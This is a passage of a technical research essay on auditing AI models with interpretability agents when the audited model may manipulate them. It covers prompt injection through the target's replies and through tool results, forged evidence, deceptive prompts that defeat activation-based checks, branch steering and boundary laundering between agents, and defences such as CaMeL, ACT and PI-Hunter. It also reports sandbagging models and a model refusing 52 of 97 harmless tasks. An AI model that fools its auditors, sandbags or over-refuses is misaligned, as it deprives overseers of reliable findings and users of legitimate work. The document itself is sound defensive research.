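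If removing a piece of text changes the conclusion, that doesn't yet prove manipulation, because removing honest evidence can do the same. Paraphrasing the text helps distinguish the two. If a plain restatement of the claim has little effect but the original wording still changes the finding, the wording probably matters more than the information. For example, forged reasoning lost most of its effect on models when researchers rewrote it in ordinary prose.

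The check can also dispel suspicion about a text. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 replied in Russian to an English message that mentioned vodka. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "vodka" with "champagne", and the model still replied in Russian. They later found training examples that paired prompts translated into English with untranslated answers, which fits the explanation that the verbaliser's output had suggested.

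One rerun with the suspect text removed or paraphrased is not enough to tell manipulation from ordinary error. If an agent succeeds on a target 35.5% of the time, about 23% of pairs of independent runs will be a failure followed by a success, even when nothing has changed. Repeated runs can also agree despite manipulation, because the same claim may remain in the agent's notes or in another reply after one copy is deleted. A language model that paraphrases the text may preserve an injected instruction or even obey it.

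The researcher can also give the same saved tool results, including the suspicious text, to a different backbone model. If the two models repeatedly reach different conclusions, the finding depends partly on which model reads the evidence. The original model may have followed an instruction that the other ignored, or it may just be worse at the task. Comparing both models on similar material without the suspicious text would help to show which.

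Agreement between backbones is reassuring only if they tend to make different mistakes. If each is wrong with probability e and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that both are wrong is

e² + ρe(1 − e).

If two models are each wrong 10% of the time, both are wrong 1% of the time when their errors are independent, but 5.5% of the time when the correlation is 0.5. Choosing models from different companies doesn't guarantee independence. In the study by Haklay and colleagues, GPT-5, which was judging Claude's answers, had memorised the same circuit as Claude.

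### Comparing routes and testing predictions

The target writes its replies directly but has less control over which features are active or how a verbaliser describes them. If the museum chatbot denies knowing about the copy while several readouts mention one, the researcher has reason to look more closely at the replies. Methods can also disagree when the target isn't manipulating any of them. In the audit by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, a sparse autoencoder revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, while the verbaliser revealed the motive behind them. A verbaliser for a later layer of the same model did not mention reward models.

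Agreement between different methods can strengthen a finding. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 gave 491 as the answer to a sum even though a rigged calculator had returned 492. The verbaliser's readouts suggested that the model had worked out its answer before calling the tool. An attribution graph, which estimates how features influence an output, supported this explanation.

Agreement between two methods would be less convincing if the same text had shaped both results. A false statement in the target's context could appear in its reply, activate related features and reappear in a verbaliser's description. Someone could also prepare a target to defeat more than one method. The deceptive prompts of Daniels and colleagues worked against both reply-based and activation-based methods.

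Intervening on activations tests a claim more directly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took a readout in which Opus 4.6 seemed to be planning to end a rhyming couplet with "rabbit" and rewrote it to be about a mouse. They used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations, then added the difference to the model's own activation. When the change was strong enough, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and most often used "mouse" or "house". This is evidence that the readout described something that affected the output.

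The edit worked only about half the time, so a failed edit would not show that a readout was false. When it did work, it could have done so by making the word "mouse" more likely in general. A second test avoided that problem because its edit did not name a number for the model to give. A prompt offering a reward for even numbers had led Opus 4.6 to answer 42, and the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the readout. This produced more odd answers than adding a random vector did.

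If the verbaliser and reconstructor share a private code, editing the verbaliser's text could have the predicted effect even though the text would mislead any other reader. A safer test would build the intervention from separate examples, without the reconstructor.

Haklay and colleagues propose a test that does not depend on anyone's description. They swap the weights of two attention heads, components that move information between token positions, and measure how much the model's predictions change. If the heads have the same function, the change should be small. In four of five tasks, groupings that did better on this test also tended to agree more with those of human experts. The test can show that an agent has grouped unlike components together, but it cannot detect a false description of a correct group.

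### Reading the raw transcript

A person can look for a command in the target's replies followed by an unexplained change in the agent's plan, which would support hijacking. If the agent collected strong evidence, then forgot it and left it out of the final report, that would point to ordinary error, as in Anthropic's sabotage audit.

The person should not rely only on the transcripts that a model scores as important. In that audit, the scores led the researcher to the right places because the model had judged individual transcripts well. But an injection could make the scoring model give the transcript containing it a low score, so the person might never read it. Also reading a random sample would reduce this risk, though the sample could miss a rare attack.

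A person reading the transcript can also make the same mistake as the agent. The museum chatbot might give a fluent, consistent but false history of the painting, and nothing in the transcript would show that it was false. The reader would need to check it against an outside source, such as the museum's records.

### A comparison with a matched clean target

A controlled experiment could measure how much manipulation adds to the agent's ordinary error rate. Researchers would train two targets from the same base model, with the same planted behaviour and, as far as possible, the same data. One target would also learn to produce manipulative text, while the other would learn to produce neutral text of similar length in the same situations. The same agent would then audit both targets many times, with identical tools and limits.

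*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* provides a partial precedent. Its researchers built a benign model, Baobab, that shared the odd habits of one of the sandbagging models, such as using too many double negatives, but did not underperform on purpose. They expected auditing agents to mistake these habits for sandbagging. They used a different base model for Baobab so that auditors could not identify the sandbagging models by their family. To measure the effect of manipulation, however, the manipulative and benign targets should have the same base model, because any other difference between them could also change the error rate.

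The agent should commit to a single conclusion, since a list of ten guesses will nearly always include a wrong one. Before the audits begin, the researchers would define a wrong finding, for example as any conclusion that fails to identify the planted behaviour. The main quantity to report is

D = w₁/n₁ − w₀/n₀,

where w₁ is the number of wrong findings in n₁ audits of the manipulative target, and w₀ and n₀ are the same counts for the clean one. If the agent was wrong in 30% of audits of the manipulative target and 10% of audits of the clean one, D would be 20 percentage points. The individual rates should appear alongside D, because an agent that nearly always fails on the clean target leaves little room for manipulation to make it worse. A behaviour like the concern for animal welfare, which the AuditBench agent usually found, would be a better choice than one it usually missed.

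The experiment would need many runs. If both error rates were about 64.5%, as in AuditBench with chat alone, 16 audits per target would give D a 95% margin of error of about 33 points, and 400 would reduce it to about 7. Even then, the result could depend on an accident in training one of the models, like the faulty KTO data, so the researchers should repeat the experiment with several separately trained pairs.

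D combines the effects of hijacking and false evidence, so researchers should also count how often the agent took actions that its assignment gave no reason for. Another pair of targets, without a planted behaviour, would show whether manipulation makes the agent report problems that do not exist. The grader should see only the agent's conclusion, without quotations from the target, because manipulative text in those quotations could sway the grader too.

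## Defences and what they cost an interpretability agent

Developers can defend an agent by training its backbone, writing defences into the prompt, filtering material before it reaches the backbone, or changing the program around the backbone. They designed most of these defences for assistants, which can safely ignore text that an auditor needs to report, so a defence can work as intended and still undermine an audit.

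### Training the backbone

Instruction-priority training teaches a model to follow the higher-ranked instruction when system, user and tool text conflict. Gros and Gleave (2026) note in *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* that, by April 2026, OpenAI's published model specification gave tool results "no authority".

StruQ and SecAlign apply similar training to prompt injection. StruQ fine-tunes a model on prompts that hold the instruction and the data in separate fields, so it learns to answer only the instruction. SecAlign also trains the model to prefer an answer to the real task over an answer to the injected one. Chang and colleagues also tried their 40 rewritten AgentDojo attacks, which fit in with the user's task, on a SecAlign model with 70 billion parameters. Seven succeeded, the same number as against GPT-5.6 Luna with no added defence. The two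 models differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of the training, but it gives no sign that the training helps against injections that resemble the task.

Both methods become expensive for reasoning models, because they train on the whole answer, including hundreds or thousands of tokens of reasoning. Activation consistency training (ACT) avoids this by training on activations. In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) start with pairs of prompts, one clean and one with an injection added. They record the original model's activations on the clean prompt, then train the model to produce the same activations on the injected one by minimising

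L = E Σ_ℓ Σ_t ‖h(injected)[ℓ, t] − h₀(clean)[ℓ, t]‖².

Here h is an activation of the model in training, h₀ is the corresponding activation of the original model, ℓ runs over every layer, and t runs over the tokens that both prompts share at the end. The prompts usually share about six such tokens, mostly the markers that close the user's turn and open the model's. If the activations match on these tokens, the model should begin its answer as though the injection weren't there. A second term applies the same loss to harmless prompts to preserve the model's ordinary abilities.

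Shah and colleagues compared ACT with output training, which teaches the model to respond to an injected prompt as the original model responded to the clean one. Both methods cut the success rate of fixed attacks to near zero on three of five models. On GPT-OSS-20B, output training did better: 4.4% of attacks succeeded on one benchmark, compared with 29.6% for ACT. But when the researchers trained an attacker against each defended model, it succeeded 57.4% of the time against output training and 37.0% against ACT. On Gemma-4-E4B, which had resisted nearly all the fixed attacks, neither method stopped the trained attacker.

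These tests used single prompts and no tools, so they can't show how ACT would perform over a long audit. ACT's training goal is also a poor fit for auditing, because it teaches a model to respond as if the injected text were absent. An agent with a perfectly trained backbone would therefore continue its audit without reporting the target's injected instructions. A developer could instead pair each injected prompt with one that describes the instruction neutrally, which might let the agent still report the injection, but Shah and colleagues did not test this.

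A cautious backbone model may also refuse legitimate tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks in a security benchmark, perhaps because the setting itself suggested an attack. An audit of a misbehaving model could easily suggest one too.

### Marking untrusted text

A developer who can't retrain the backbone can change how the prompt presents the target's words. Spotlighting marks or encodes untrusted text, and sandwich prompting repeats the assignment after it. Both add little overhead, but they work only if the backbone follows the marking or the repeated assignment.

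Gros and Gleave tested whether a grader is safest when the answer it is grading arrives as a tool result, as the instruction hierarchy implies by giving tool results the least authority. They had seven models mark school maths answers right or wrong, score answers from 1 to 10, and choose the better of two answers. The answer arrived either in a user message or as the output of a mock tool, with or without a warning that it might be manipulative. For each combination, three other models wrote attack strings meant to earn a good mark on any question. These models refined the strings over seven rounds on 20 questions, and the researchers then tested the best ones on 60 new questions.

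In 60 comparisons, presenting the answer as a tool result clearly raised the attack success rate in 29 and lowered it in only one. The other 30 showed no clear difference. The harm was most consistent in maths marking, where the average success rates for four of the models were:

| Model | User message | User message, with warning | Tool result | Tool result, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 43% | 2% | 60% | 63% |
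| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66% | 36% | 91% | 28% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 57% | 52% | 91% | 85% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 26% | 34% | 53% | 15% |

Many of the successful strings claimed that the answer had already passed a check. Gros and Gleave suggest that such a claim is more convincing in a tool result because models learn during training that tools are often a source of truth. The effect was smaller and less consistent in the other two tasks. When the models scored from 1 to 10, the attack success rate rose from 42% to 96% for Qwen3-8B but did not clearly change for GPT-5.4.

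An interpretability agent normally receives its target's replies as tool results, so this weakness could affect its ordinary work. The figures for Haiku 4.5 are especially relevant because the AuditBench agent runs on that model. A target could claim that an earlier audit had verified its honesty, and the agent would read the claim where it normally receives facts. Moving replies into user messages might make such claims less persuasive, but it would also give any command in them a user's authority. The study measured only false verdicts, not whether agents obeyed such commands. Adding a warning would burden an investigation very little, but a developer should still test it on the agent's underlying model, since the same kind of warning nearly eliminated attacks on GPT-5.4 in one arrangement and did nothing in the other.

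### Detectors and PI-Hunter

Detectors try to catch injections before they affect the backbone's actions. Chang and colleagues tried three on their 40 rewritten cases, with GPT-5.6 Luna as the backbone. The first was a small classifier trained to recognise injections. PromptArmor has a language model find and delete the injected text. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's task hidden and looks for actions that appear in both runs, since an action that doesn't depend on the task probably came from an injection.

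The classifier and PromptArmor each let 3 of the 40 attacks through, compared with 7 without a defence. MELON let 8 through, probably because a conditional injection may stay inactive when the agent can't see the user's task. The agent completed 90% of the users' tasks with PromptArmor but only 40% with the classifier.

PromptArmor therefore looks like a good choice for an assistant, but in an audit it would delete the sentence a researcher most wants to see. It could instead replace the sentence with a neutral notice and save the original for the researcher, which would preserve the evidence but stop the agent from following it up. False alarms are also a bigger problem in an audit, because encoded strings and remarks about graders can look like injections but be real evidence of misbehaviour. None of the three detectors would catch a calm, false answer about a painting, because it contains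 no instruction.

*PI-Hunter* (He, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) looks for planted injections before an agent is deployed. It first lists the agent's tools and the outside sources they can reach. For each risky source, it writes a realistic request that leads the agent to open the source and quote or summarise its contents. A language model then checks the record of the run for signs of an injection, and PI-Hunter revises its requests accordingly. When it confirms an injection, it temporarily blocks that route so the search moves on to others. By default it starts with five requests and runs for ten rounds.

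On AgentDojo with Gemini 3.1 Pro, PI-Hunter exposed 82% of the instructions planted by the strongest attack method, while an agent searching without it exposed 44%. With the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, PI-Hunter exposed only 49%, which fell to 39% when the agent used spotlighting and to 19% with a filter called PIGuard. Some of that drop occurred because the defences had blocked injections, but even without a defence PI-Hunter missed about half, so finding nothing is weak evidence that a source is clean. He et al. have not tested PI-Hunter outside benchmarks and do not propose permanent fixes for what it finds.

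PI-Hunter is best suited to material that exists before an audit begins. A researcher could run it on a feature dictionary and its example texts, and one cleaned dictionary would protect every later audit that used it. It is less suited to the target's replies, which don't exist until someone questions the target, and a target that adapts to its questioner may behave differently in a rehearsal. The model that checks PI-Hunter's records also needs protection, because it has to read the hostile text.

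### Fixing the plan in advance

Training, warnings and detectors all depend on a language model making the right judgement. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) argue instead that once an agent has read untrusted text, the surrounding system should make it impossible for that text to trigger a consequential action. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees, so each of their six patterns limits what the agent can do.

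In one pattern, the agent commits to a list of actions before it reads anything untrusted. If a user asks it to email today's schedule to their boss, it commits to reading the calendar and sending one email to a fixed address. An instruction hidden in a calendar entry can't add a recipient, but it can change the email's contents. Similarly, the target of an audit couldn't add steps but could still corrupt the findings.

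Another pattern uses two models. A quarantined reader, which has no tools, processes untrusted text for a privileged model that plans and acts. CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) combines this pattern with a program written in advance and a record of where each piece of data came from. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. In one of its examples, an agent has to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and send him a message about a meeting.

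1. The privileged model sees the request and the tool descriptions, but not the channel. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that reads the channel, extracts the address and sends the message.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the messages.
3. The program passes the messages to the quarantined reader, which must return an email address.
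4. The interpreter stores the address with tags that record where it came from and who may see it. Anything computed from the address inherits these tags.
5. Before it sends the message, the interpreter applies a security policy to the tool call and the tags on its inputs. A policy might allow only recipients from a trusted source.

An injection in the channel can't add a step to the program, but it can make the reader return the attacker's address. The policy then blocks the message. It also blocks the message when the address really is Bob's, because that address came from the channel too.

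Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5 on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks without any injections, and it completed 49. The plan didn't do what the user wanted in 22 tasks and broke a security policy in at least 17. They expect stronger planning models to reduce the first kind of failure.

The security results are much better. Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted AgentDojo so that one agent delegates work to several others. Attacks succeeded in 12.9% of runs on average across five models without CaMeL, and in 0.2% when every agent used it. Two older models accounted for most of the attacks that succeeded without it. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, so this benchmark can't show how much security CaMeL would add to a strong model.

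Estimates of how much CaMeL reduces task performance vary. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its performance on AgentDojo as comparable to that of undefended agents. On a different benchmark, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL lowered task success by 21.6 percentage points on average and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. In the test by Chang and colleagues, it let through 1 of the 40 rewritten attacks, the best result of any defence, but the agent completed only 27.5% of the tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues had switched off the security policies, which may explain part of the difference. They also had to document the format of every tool's output, because the planner writes code to process results it will never see. This is easy for a table of activation strengths, but the format of a verbaliser's output reveals almost nothing about its content.

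### When agents pass on their findings

Protecting each agent separately can still let an injected instruction pass from one agent to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested three agents that each ran CaMeL. A coordinating agent fetched information about job applicants through a database agent, summarised it, and asked a third agent to send the summary to a colleague. An instruction planted in the database survived in the summary, which became part of the request to the third agent. That agent treated the request as coming from its user, so it also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. The researchers call this boundary laundering, and it explained every successful attack on agents running CaMeL separately.

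Their solution, multi-CaMeL, gives agents one channel for instructions, which may not depend on any tool output, and another for data, which the receiving agent's planner can pass to tools but can't read. This stopped every attack in the benchmark and lowered task success by only another 3.2 points on average.

Multi-CaMeL would probably hinder interpretability agents more than other agents, because interpretability agents often need to pass on what they have learned, as Anthropic's parallel investigators did. An investigator that noticed an odd reply could not use words from it when asking another investigator to follow it up. It could send the reply as data, but the second investigator's planner would have to decide what to do without reading it.

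### Choosing among permitted branches

A plan can include branches for different results, which gives the target some influence over what happens next. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) applied CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planner never sees the screen. It writes a program that branches on questions such as whether a cookie notice is visible, and a quarantined reader answers each one yes or no.

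The average plan had 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 tool calls and 4 branches for AgentDojo. On 109 tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a single plan succeeded 28% of the time, and at least one of five plans succeeded on 57% of the tasks. The system used 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent, and a variant that planned one step at a time used 29.6 times as many.

An attacker could still deceive the reader and send the program down a harmful branch that the planner had written for another purpose. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. They disguised an advertisement as a cookie notice, and the agent clicked it and went to the attacker's site. Checking the page's underlying code stopped some versions of the attack but not others. A specially altered image also got past a second model that checked the first one's answer.

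An audit program could choose its final verdict with a branch, for example by writing "no concealment found" whenever the reader answers no. The planner wrote those words, so they are tagged as trusted, but the target influenced the answer that selected them. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) shows that tags are not enough for every plan if they track data but ignore such choices. CaMeL has a strict mode that tags the choices too. In an audit, though, nearly every conclusion depends on the target, so a policy against untrusted conclusions would block every report. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) observes that such systems often relax their guarantees to stay usable. Tags would be more useful to an auditor as a record of which replies a finding depends on, since the researcher could then repeat the audit without those replies.

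### Narrow permissions

Restricting an agent's tools hinders an investigation less than any other defence does. An agent rarely needs outside network access to study a model, and it can keep a log without being able to erase it. The AuditBench agent deletes files at the end of a run. If the surrounding program archived those files, a hijacked agent could not destroy evidence it had already saved.

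Some developers also require a person to approve sensitive actions, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded reviewers may approve unsafe ones. Reviewing an auditing agent's actions is harder because it uses the same tool call to ask useful and wasted questions. Permissions can therefore limit the damage from hijacking, but they can't ensure that the agent examines the right evidence.

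### The museum audit with an isolated planner

No published study appears to have tested an isolated interpretability agent, but the museum audit illustrates how one might work. The planner reads only the researcher's assignment and the museum's catalogue. Before the chatbot has answered anything, the planner writes several versions of a question for each work on display, asking whether it is the original. A program asks each version in a new conversation and then queries the verbaliser. A reader without tools takes one reply or readout at a time and fills in a form.

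| Field | Permitted entries |
|---|---|
| Status of the work | Original, copy or not stated |
| Certainty | A whole number from 0 to 4 |
| Text addressed to a reader or evaluator | Yes or no |
| Supporting passage | Start and end positions, at most 12 words apart |

The program rejects any other entry. It also copies the supporting passage from the source itself, so the reader can't invent a quotation.

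Code then chooses the next test. For each painting, it computes

g = r − s,

where r is the share of readouts that the reader marked as describing a copy and s is the same share for the chatbot's replies. If 9 of 20 readouts about the harbour scene mention a copy and none of the 20 replies do, g is 0.45. If g is close to zero for every other painting, the program spends its remaining queries on the harbour scene. At the end, the planner receives the counts and the quoted passages and writes the report.

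Another check could cover the whole plan. Nikolaou and colleagues extended CaMeL to build CaMeLoT, which examines a program before it runs and can enforce rules about the order of its steps. In a simulated security office, CaMeLoT caught all seven plans they had deliberately made unsafe, including one that left out a required action, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one of them. A researcher could use such a rule to forbid a clean verdict until the program has tested every painting through both replies and readouts.

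The first three fields of the form allow 3 × 5 × 2 = 30 combinations, so each reply can convey at most log₂ 30, or about 4.9 bits, through them and can't use them to pass a written command to the planner. The quoted passage is riskier, because 12 words are enough for a short command. A stricter version would give the planner only a number for each passage and have the software insert the words into the finished report, but then the planner couldn't judge whether a denial sounded evasive.

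The next table compares the original agent with the stricter version.

| What the audit encounters | Possible effect on the original agent | Possible effect on the isolated audit |
|---|---|---|
| A reply that orders the agent to delete its notes | It deletes them | None, because the reader has no tools and the form has no place for the order |
| A reply that tells its reader to record the work as original | It reports the work as original | The reader makes a false entry for that reply |
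| A fluent lie about the painting | It believes the lie | The reader records the lie accurately |
| A readout that wrongly omits the copy | It drops the lead | g falls, and the code may move on to another painting |

Isolation stops the first of these, hijacking by an unrelated command. The second is also an injected instruction, but with isolation it can affect only one entry at a time. Isolation does not protect against the last two, which are false evidence.

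Reading each reply separately helps less in an audit than in office work. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an agent that sorts files into invoices and other documents, using a separate reader for each file. A hostile file can get itself misclassified, but it can't affect the others. In an audit, the same target writes every reply, so it could corrupt the whole table one entry at a time. The form also resembles the maths marking studied by Gros and Gleave, where an attacker had to change only one word of the verdict and often succeeded.

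### What the form leaves out

The original museum agent considered copies only after a feature label and a readout mentioned them. The isolated planner has to anticipate them. If its form had fields only for the artist, date and price, the table would not record a replacement painting, however often the readouts described one.

Real audits also produce findings that nobody had planned for. For example, a form written for AuditBench's planted behaviours would have had no field for the targets' habit of inventing messages from the user. Computer tasks are more predictable. Cookie notices appear on many websites, so Foerster and colleagues could prepare for them once and reuse the same steps. They found that the planner has to cover many more possibilities when a task is vague, and finding out whether a model is hiding anything is a very vague task.

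Scoring how unusual each reply seems would recover some of these findings. The program could send the highest-scoring replies to a person, who can read them without handing control to the target. But this review takes human time, which interpretability agents are supposed to save. A hostile reply might also persuade the reader scoring it to give it a low score.

Researchers could instead divide the work between two agents. The first, a scout, would read everything freely but have permission only to question the target and request readouts. The second would then test the scout's leads in an isolated audit. A hijacked scout might waste its run or hide something important, but it could not change the second agent's records or confirm a finding by itself. However, a lead in the scout's own words could carry an injection to the isolated planner, as the summary did in the boundary-laundering attack.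 The researcher could restate each lead, though this would take time. Alternatively, the scout could fill in a template with a catalogue number, a language and a type of test, but then it could pass on only the kinds of lead that someone had foreseen.
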